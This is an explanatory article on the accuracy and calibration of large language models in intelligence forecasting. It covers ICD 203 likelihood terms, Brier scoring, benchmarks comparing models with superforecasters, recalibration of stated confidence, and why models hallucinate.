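# How accurate, calibrated and safe to rely on large language models are in intelligence analysis

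## What an intelligence judgment claims and how it can be scored

Intelligence analysis is the work of turning incomplete, and sometimes deliberately misleading, information into judgments that officials can use. Government analysts have begun to do part of this work with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and write prose, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. How far an analyst can rely on an LLM depends a good deal on the task, and estimates of future events are the hardest output to check. An invented example:

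> It is likely that country A will test a missile by June; we have low confidence.

This sentence contains an event, a likelihood and a confidence level. The event is the missile test. The likelihood, "likely", is a claim about how probable the test is. The confidence level, "low", rates the evidence and reasoning behind that claim.

An analyst needs to define the predicted event precisely. A launch that fails after ten seconds may or may not count as a test, and "by June" could mean by 31 May or by 30 June. Unless the analyst settles such points beforehand, two honest reviewers could disagree in July about whether the judgment came true.

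### Likelihood and confidence

US agencies take their likelihood terms from a common scale in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. An analyst who puts a probability into words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
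|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands differ a lot in width. "Likely" spans 25 percentage points, so it covers both a 56 percent chance and a 79 percent chance, while "almost certain" spans four. Neighboring bands also share endpoints, so an analyst who estimates exactly 55 percent could write either "roughly even chance" or "likely".

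Confidence, unlike likelihood, has no such scale. Under ICD 203, it may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. Two judgments can therefore have the same likelihood but different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a coin can put heads at 50 percent with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give the first a 50 percent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because one good tip could change that estimate a lot.

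ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Readers can easily misread "likely" followed by "low confidence" as "not so likely after all". The invented judgment breaks this rule even though a semicolon separates the two. A version that follows the rule would be: "Country A will likely test a missile by 30 June. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source whose access we cannot confirm." The second sentence now also gives the reason for the confidence rating, so a reader can see what kind of new report would change it.

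The rule has not ended the confusion. A study by researchers at the National Intelligence University, released by ODNI (2024), attributes much of it to ICD 203's failure to define confidence levels. Most agencies had settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All of them put the quality of the sources first. Some also weighed the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the potential for deception. "Low confidence" may therefore mean thin sourcing at one agency and a hard question at another. The researchers also noticed that most products seemed to default to "moderate", and readers can't learn much from a rating that most products share. The study's information ends in April 2019, so individual agencies may have tightened their guidance since, but ICD 203 as amended in 2022 still contains no definition.

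A deeper problem is that the two scales are separate but not independent. The researchers illustrate this with two hypothetical judgments. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is plausible when held with moderate confidence. But they call "Sylvania almost certainly will invade" nonsensical when held with low confidence, because evidence too weak to support confidence is also too weak to justify a probability above 95 percent. That seems right for an invasion, but it is less clear at the other end of the probability scale. An analyst with no reporting on two peaceful neighbors could reasonably see "almost no chance" of war tomorrow because such wars are rare. ICD 203 does not settle whether a long record of quiet counts as good evidence and so justifies high confidence.

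### The Brier score

Once the outcome is known, a reviewer can score the likelihood. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up both outcomes of each question, which doubles every figure. Some studies still use it, so it pays to check before comparing published scores.)

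Here are five invented forecasts:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A tests a missile by 30 June | 0.70 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Country B passes its budget on time | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Country C devalues its currency | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A ceasefire in country D lasts the summer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Country E recalls its ambassador | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.102. The ceasefire accounts for about 70 percent of the total. If the forecaster had put it at 95 percent, it would have added 0.90 instead of 0.36, so the score penalizes a confident error much more heavily than a mild one.

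The score also rewards honest reporting. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Moving the reported number toward 50 percent to look cautious, or away from it to look decisive, makes the expected score worse.

To score an intelligence product, a reviewer first has to convert its probability term into a number for the formula. The reviewer might use the midpoint of the term's band, which is 67.5 percent for "likely". If the missile test happens, the judgment then scores 0.11. But the analyst may have had 55 percent in mind, which would score 0.20, or 80 percent, which would score 0.04. If analysts record a number alongside the term, the reviewer doesn't have to guess.

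The formula does not include the confidence level, so two analysts who both call the same event "likely" get the same score, even if one has high confidence and the other low. A reviewer could still check whether high-confidence judgments are better calibrated than low-confidence ones, but if most products default to "moderate", there will be few of either to compare.

### Base rates and calibration

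A forecaster can get a low Brier score without any insight by predicting the base rate, meaning how often a kind of event happens. Suppose five of 100 countries have a coup in a given year. A forecaster who knows nothing about any of the countries and answers 5 percent for each will score 0.0475. That is less than half the 0.102 from the five forecasts above, but only because the questions were easier, since most countries don't have coups. In general, a constant forecast at the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which gets very small for rare events. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a score means little until someone compares it with what a base-rate forecast would have scored on the same questions.

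The constant forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The forecaster gave each of a hundred events a 5 percent probability, and five of them happened. Yet the forecasts are useless to an official deciding which embassy to evacuate, because they give every country the same probability.

Now compare a second forecaster, who gives ten of the countries 50 percent and the other ninety 1 percent. All five coups occur among the ten. This forecaster scores 0.025, a little over half the constant forecaster's score, without ever having called a coup more likely than not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two virtues:

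Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions and is 0.0475 for both forecasters. Resolution measures how much outcomes differ between groups of cases that received different forecasts. It is zero for the constant forecaster and 0.0225 for the second. Calibration error is zero for the constant forecaster and about 0.0001 for the second, who is far more useful despite being very slightly worse calibrated.

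Measuring calibration also takes many judgments. If a perfectly calibrated analyst makes twenty judgments at 70 percent, about ten to eighteen of the events may happen by chance. That range, 50 to 90 percent, is wider than the whole "likely" band. A single failed "likely" judgment does not show that an analyst is poorly calibrated, since events in that band should fail to happen 20 to 45 percent of the time.

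Base rates are still a reasonable place to start. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) argues that intelligence analysts often give them too little weight. Jackisch, who works at the Methodology Lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, proposes that analysts start from the base rate and move toward their own reading of the case, going further the more confident they are. A weighted average with invented weights illustrates the idea. Suppose the base rate for a missile test is 30 percent and the analyst's own reading of the case is 80 percent. With low confidence, the analyst might move a quarter of the way, to 42.5 percent ("unlikely"). With high confidence, the analyst might move three quarters of the way, to 67.5 percent ("likely").

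This gives confidence a clear purpose, which it lacks under ICD 203. It would also change what the printed rating means. If low confidence has already moved the probability toward the base rate, a reader who sees "low confidence" beside it may discount the judgment a second time.

### What US agencies have disclosed about LLMs

Some of the AI work that US agencies have described produces output that people can check immediately. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in 2025, in areas including data processing and language translation. A second linguist can compare a translation with the original, and anyone with the source documents can check a summary against them. Sorting large volumes of material is harder to check. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reports that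 David Imbordino, who heads cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, spoke in September 2026 of using AI to "triage so much more" of what the agency collects. An analyst will see any false alarms among the items the system flags, but to find what it missed, someone has to read a sample of the rest.

Drafting comes closer to estimating. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help "draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Comparing a draft against standards can be quite mechanical. For example, a program could catch a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. But nobody can check whether "likely" was the right term for the missile test until the deadline has passed. Ellis also said that the AI "won't do the thinking"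 for analysts. Drafting and thinking are hard to separate, though, because a system that drafts a key judgment may also propose its likelihood term, and the analyst then starts from that proposal.

Ellis added that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further, describing a report with no human involvement. Neither outlet gave the report's subject or accuracy. No official in these accounts describes an LLM forecasting events or gives a score for such forecasts. Evidence on LLM forecasting has to come mostly from public forecasting questions and laboratory tasks, which may differ from classified work in important ways.

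Under ODNI's directive *Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025), staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge, reject or replace the AI's output. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery, already labels some products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. The label also shows whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. A similar note on a written estimate could show a reviewer whether an LLM translated the sources or proposed the word "likely".

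### Three checks on an LLM-assisted judgment

If an LLM proposed that word for the missile test, the reviewer should compare the system's Brier score on similar resolved questions with the scores of human forecasters and of a base-rate forecast on the same questions.

A system can have a good average score and still be poorly calibrated, so its stated confidence should be checked separately. Events that it gives a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. The evidence behind the confidence level must also be real, because LLMs sometimes hallucinate, presenting false or unsupported statements as fact.

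The last thing to review is **the analyst's use of the system**. People tend to accept a machine's output even when the evidence should have led them to reject it, which is called automation bias. If the analyst wrote down a probability before seeing the model's, the reviewer can see whether the analyst changed it afterward and ask what evidence justified the change.

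## Checking the record: LLM forecasts against human forecasters

Researchers have scored LLM forecasts against human ones since 2023, and the results have changed a lot in three years. Most of the tests use public platforms such as Metaculus, where people assign probabilities to questions with deadlines and written rules for settling them. The human benchmark is usually the median or average of a crowd's forecasts, which is hard to beat because individual forecasters' errors partly cancel out.

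### The early tests

On its own, GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than the human median in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and drew 843 participants (Schoenegger and Park, 2023, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*). Its forecasts were not significantly different from answering 50 percent to every question.

One likely handicap was a lack of current news. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system to supply it. An LLM splits a question into sub-questions and writes search queries, and the system fetches articles from news services. A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, then summarizes the relevant ones. Several LLM runs use these summaries to reason through the question in writing, and each produces a probability. The system drops the extreme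 answers and averages the rest.

The researchers tested it on 914 yes/no questions that had opened after the models' training data ended. For each question they simulated forecasts at up to five past dates, using only news from before the date. The best model without any news had a Brier score of 0.208. The full system did better, but how close it came to the crowd depended on the questions:

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Average of the two |
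|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30 and 70 percent | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates only | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The system scored slightly better than the crowd only where the crowd was unsure. A score of 0.240 is hardly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent, so these were questions the crowd knew very little about. The last column is more encouraging, because averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's beat either one alone in every row. This means the system's forecasts contained information that the crowd's didn't.

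Tests on past questions also have a weakness, because the system may read the answer in an article that a search service has misdated. In its synthesis *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus therefore puts more trust in tests on questions that are still open.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) combined forecasts from twelve models instead of supplying models with news. It put 31 yes/no questions from a live Metaculus tournament to each model three times, within 48 hours of each question's opening. The models' median forecasts were more accurate than forecasting 50 percent on every question, and did not differ significantly in accuracy from those of the 925 human participants. With only 31 questions, however, the test could have missed a noticeable human advantage. The models also leaned toward "yes", with an average forecast well above 50 percent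 even though the outcomes split almost evenly. Adding more models with the same lean would not have removed it.

### ForecastBench and the parity result

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that gives AI systems 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) divides them into two types. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public data series. One was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average, using counts from the conflict database ACLED. The other 250 are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by 30 September 2025. On the main leaderboard, entrants see a recent market forecast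 for each market question and can use search tools or combine several models.

LLMs are compared with a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). If the trend continued, LLMs would match them around November 2026.

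In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if both sides were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. All are well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the data do not establish a difference, though a small real gap could easily produce a p-value of 0.14, so they do not establish equality either.

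Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute considers dataset questions more favorable to LLMs, because a forecaster can do fairly well on them by looking up data and working out base rates.

The superforecasters in this comparison answered their questions in July 2024, and today's systems answer different ones. To compare them, the institute estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's Brier score. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from the scores of forecasters whose question sets overlap, which links a 2026 system to the 2024 human forecasters through a chain of intermediate models. The institute warns that this extrapolation becomes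 less reliable over time. It promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### Current professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving the same new questions to AI forecasting systems ("bots") and to ten of its professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, took their median forecast, and compared it with the professionals' median on 99 shared questions. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

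Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series to date. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No (p = 0.935) |

The scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point gap on a yes/no question means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the bots did. A gap of a quarter of a point is negligible.

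The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in the spring result ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out anything like the 20-point gap of 2025 on questions of this kind. The p-value of 0.935 does not prove a tie, however.

Individual professionals did better than the team result suggests. In the summer contest, four of the ten beat every bot. But bots also do well in open competition. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that as of 20 August they held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. He is a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that the best LLMs could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

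### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, disputes the parity claim. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but each of its objections deserves checking.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) is right to criticize ForecastBench's old baseline, and the institute had already conceded the main point. But that criticism no longer supports the case for a human lead. Good Judgment pointed to Metaculus as a better-kept benchmark on which professionals were winning "by a large margin", which was true of the contests through mid-2025. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), published in September after Good Judgment's reply, reported that in the spring current human forecasters were barely ahead of current bots on the same questions.

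The objection about working alone is stronger. Good Judgment's superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the company cites trials in which teams outperformed individuals. On ForecastBench they worked largely alone, with little updating. An average of about eight people answered each question, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, compared with 16 or more in the company's ordinary work. Metaculus doesn't settle this point because it takes the median of ten professionals' forecasts, which cancels some errors but involves no discussion among them, and it scores each forecast at a single moment. A team that deliberates might still beat the best systems, but constant updating could also help the bots, since a system can rerun its search every hour.

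Good Judgment also says that the questions are unlike those of real decision-makers, citing, among other examples, a ForecastBench market question about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Typical Metaculus questions from the spring were about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing. The objection is too sweeping, because the India–Pakistan question is much closer to an analyst's work, but nobody has reported a separate parity result for questions of that kind.

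The last objection concerns copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, as Bastani and colleagues reported themselves, and it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much such copying is worth. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 50:

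| Forecaster on market questions | Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the baseline models' apparent skill therefore came from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market's price on the due date, though this is a tough comparison because the price shown to entrants was ten days older. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry demonstrably beat the due-date price.

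Copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score, because even a perfect copy of the later price would get only 72.3. But both Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, may have started from a price and improved on it. The ranking does not show how well either would do without one. The same doubt applies to a Financial Times test of an AI forecaster on Federal Reserve decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market, but it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its written reasoning.

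### What models know without news or prices

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without either aid, giving them only the question and asking for a probability. Its Resolved Market Forecasting benchmark contains 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that had resolved on or after 30 June 2025, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. One of the two smaller Qwen models did no better than the base rate, and the other did worse.

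The Claude models beat a forecaster who never reads the question, but only by 0.024 to 0.033. The calibration error in the Opus model's score was small, at 0.012, so its probabilities roughly matched how often events happened. But the resolution component of its score was only 0.034 out of a possible 0.215, which means those probabilities did little to separate events that happened from events that didn't.

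Even these results may overstate Sonnet 4.6's forecasting ability. Its training data ran to January 2026, and the study's appendix lists about 480 questions that resolved between its predecessor's cutoff and that date. The training data could have included some of the answers, yet Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other models.

Only 34 of the questions concerned geopolitics, which is too few to rank the models. On these, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. The small Qwen model that did worse than the base rate overall scored 0.149, much better than Opus 4.6. A few surprising outcomes could produce that order, so an agency that used it to choose a model would be relying mostly on luck.

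The models tend to be wrong about the same events, which is the study's most useful finding for analysts. On the later questions, the correlation between two models' squared errors averaged 0.62 across all pairs, 0.75 among the four Claude models, and 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Li and colleagues suggest that the models all tend to give forecasts near the base rate when they are uncertain.

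Suppose an analyst asks four models about the missile test and all four answer close to 70 percent. It is tempting to treat this as four opinions. If n equally noisy forecasts have errors with a pairwise correlation of ρ, their average keeps this share of a single forecast's error variance:

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With four independent forecasters the share is 25 percent, so averaging removes three quarters of the variance. With ρ at 0.75 it is 81 percent, and the three extra models have removed less than a fifth. (The study measured correlation between squared errors, which is a slightly different quantity, so 81 percent is only a rough guide.)

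Agreement between forecasters is good evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Analysts already apply this rule to human sources when they count two reports that trace back to the same informant as one. Agreement between models that learned from much of the same text is weaker evidence for a similar reason, and if the models also retrieve the same news article, they share its mistakes. Some errors are correlated only because nobody could have expected the event, but they still mislead an analyst who took the agreement as confirmation.

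Choosing models from different companies should help somewhat, judging by the lower correlation between Claude and Qwen, but adding models indiscriminately doesn't. In the summer Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the top ten. A human forecast may be a better second opinion than another model's. Averaging with the crowd's forecasts improved the system that Halawi and colleagues built, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that simply averaging human and machine forecasts beat letting the model revise its answer after seeing the human median.

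### From public questions to intelligence questions

An agency would learn more from a model's parity with superforecasters if it knew how accurate its own analysts were. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), the best-known measurement of analysts' accuracy, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy.

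Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the US intelligence agencies' internal prediction market with the agencies' written reports and found the market more accurate. However, the reports expressed likelihood in words, so other analysts had to read them and supply the probabilities. Mandel replied in 2019 that it was too soon to tell which was better. None of these studies tested an LLM on the same questions as the analysts, and their scores cannot be compared directly with ForecastBench's because the questions differ in difficulty.

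Intelligence questions also differ from public ones in ways that could favor either side. Analysts have secret sources, so if the best evidence about the missile test is an intercepted message, a system that searches the news will miss it. Even if the agency supplied the intercept, the system's record on public questions would be little evidence of how it would weigh it. Systems scored poorly when given only the question, which suggests that their accuracy depends heavily on what they can read.

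Some of what a model reads may be deliberately false. Country A might move launchers in view of satellites to suggest a test that it does not intend. A filter like the one in Halawi and colleagues' system checks whether an article is relevant, so a planted story can pass it. None of the forecasting tests described here measured resistance to deception. Human analysts fall for deception too, and whether they resist it better than models is unknown.

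Many intelligence questions have no market price. Polymarket may list a question about a ceasefire, but it is unlikely to list one about whether a particular general will back the president. The fall from 68.1 to 51.5 among ForecastBench's baseline models suggests that models may forecast such questions less accurately, although those models also lacked search tools, and a system that can look for evidence should lose less. An agency can measure the loss by testing its own system with market prices and other people's forecasts blocked.

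Officials also often ask conditional questions, such as whether country A will test a missile if its neighbor holds a military exercise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected a new benchmark to measure this better within a few months.

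## Turning a model's stated confidence into the wording of a judgment

If an LLM gives the missile test a 96 percent chance, that estimate falls in ICD 203's "almost certain" band. An analyst should use that term only if events that the model rates at 96 percent nearly always happen. Calibration tests suggest that they often don't, although the figures from one prominent test make the problem look much worse than it was.

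### KalshiBench and its 62-point gap

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, and tested five leading models of the time on it. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Each model had to reason in writing, answer "yes" or "no", and give a number from 0 to 100.

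Nel concluded that all five models were overconfident, GPT-5.2 most of all. GPT-5.2 gave 104 confidence scores between 90 and 100, with an average of 95.9. By Nel's count, it was right in 33.7 percent of those cases, a gap of 62 points.

This result is strange. A forecaster that is wrong two times out of three when most certain would be quite useful, because one could bet against its forecasts. The result is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's overall accuracy of 65.3 percent.

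Nel's tables suggest a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-5.2 reported its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", so the model should have given a low number when it expected "no". It answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. If it answered "no" with 96 percent confidence and was right, the scoring counted a failed 96 percent forecast of "yes".

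The arithmetic supports this reading. Multiplying the "accuracy" in each of GPT-5.2's bands by the number of forecasts in that band and adding the results gives 121. That is exactly the number of questions that resolved "yes", whereas the model answered 196 correctly. The column therefore shows how often events happened, which is the wrong figure to compare with a model's confidence when that confidence is in a "no".

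Nel's separate table of error rates avoids the problem. It appears to treat a 5 percent chance of "yes" as 95 percent confidence in "no", since its average confidence for Claude Opus 4.5 is 73.8 percent, while that model's raw numbers average about 44. It then checks whether the answer was right, which works for either way of reporting confidence:

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported gap in top band | Wrong when over 90% confident |
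|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 24.6 points | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 47.9 points | 32.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 57.1 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 62.2 points | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 62.9 points | 14.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the widest reported gap but the lowest error rate. GPT-5.2 was right about 72 percent of the time in its most confident answers, so its gap shrinks to about 24 points. These GPT-5.2 figures are approximate because no whole number of errors out of 104 gives 27.7 percent, so the two tables must cover slightly different forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, so its gap remains 24.6 points, but that figure is based on only 20 forecasts.

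The models were still overconfident, but less so. Two of Nel's other conclusions are more doubtful. The finding that four of the five models did worse than the base rate depends on the same scoring, and the finding that extended reasoning harms calibration is based mainly on GPT-5.2. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. It also found that newer models were not always better calibrated, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

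Later tests show that the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models' probabilities for football results broadly matched how often those results occurred, with no consistent overconfidence. But in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model's estimates of its chances of solving 87 open mathematical conjectures averaged 62 percent, and it solved nine, or about 10 percent. It tended to give higher estimates to the conjectures it could solve, so the estimates were informative even though they were far too high. Neither task closely resembles intelligence analysis, so an agency cannot use either result to decide how much to adjust a model's stated probabilities.

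### Recalibrating from a log

GPT-5.2's record can serve as a worked example. Suppose it had answered the missile question with 96 percent confidence, and that its record on Kalshi questions applied:

| Model's answer | Chance of a test on the model's word | Chance of a test on its record |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", 96% confident | 96%: almost certain | 72%: likely |
| "No", 96% confident | 4%: almost no chance | 28%: unlikely |

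To make this correction for its own system, an agency needs a log of resolved forecasts. Each entry should give the question, the date, the system and prompt, the model's number and the outcome. It should also state whether the number means the probability of the event or confidence in the answer, a detail KalshiBench got wrong. The analyst can then look up past forecasts with similar numbers and use the share that came true as the corrected figure.

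Twenty similar forecasts are too few to show which term fits a model's stated confidence, just as they are too few to judge a human analyst. But if 72 out of 100 came true, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 63 to 80 percent, which fits inside the "likely" band.

When the log is too thin for separate bands, a standard alternative is Platt scaling, which fits one curve to all the forecasts:

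corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × p + B))

Here p is the model's probability, and A and B are the constants that best fit the outcomes in the log. If A were 4 and B were −3, a stated probability of 96 percent would become 70 percent, and 50 percent would become 27 percent.

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested Platt scaling on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. It cut the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4's probabilities and the observed frequencies from 10.4 percentage points to 3.4, and lowered the model's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order, so it did not make the model better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't. If the model rated a quiet border as more dangerous than a tense one, the corrected probability for the quiet border will still be higher.

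The correction can also widen the gap on other questions. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling reduced the average gap from 11.1 points to 7.9 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions. When Dai and colleagues applied the same correction to Kalshi questions, the gap grew from 9.7 points to 14.8. One likely reason is that A and B depend on how often the logged events happened. If most of them never happened, the curve lowers every forecast, and lowers them too much on questions where "yes" is more common. A correction learned from questions about elections could fail in this way on questions about missile tests.

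Dai and colleagues' own method did better on the Kalshi questions, cutting Qwen3-32B's gap to 5.9 points. It uses a second, small language model that reads each question and the first model's forecast. They trained it on 7,824 resolved questions and human forecasts of the same events, far more data than most agencies could assemble on any one subject.

A new model version also needs a new log, and a new prompt may need one too. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of overlapping stock-market outcomes and checked whether the answers were consistent. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 40 and 38 percent, but put the chance of one or the other happening at 82 percent. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the requester's phone battery was at 70 percent,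 made one model's forecasts less coherent. Asking about all the related outcomes in a single prompt removed nearly all the incoherence. An analyst could similarly ask for the chance of a test and the chance of no test in one prompt, and check that they add up to 100 percent.

### Why models state false facts

Recalibrating a model's stated confidence does not correct false statements in the surrounding text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace these to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling or grammar from patterns in that text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Much of what analysts look up, such as the name of a deputy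 commander or the date of a minor test, may be of this kind.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10 percent chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", and developers who tune models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

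Current models differ enormously in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with what it calls a "hallucination rate".

It would be easy to read a rate of 60 percent as meaning that 60 percent of a model's answers are false. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and it is the share of those on which the model guesses instead of declining. Consider two invented models that each face 100 questions:

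| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 13% |

Model B has a far lower hallucination rate, but its answers are twice as likely to be false. An analyst choosing a system needs both figures, because the hallucination rate shows how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and the last column shows how far to trust the answers it gives.

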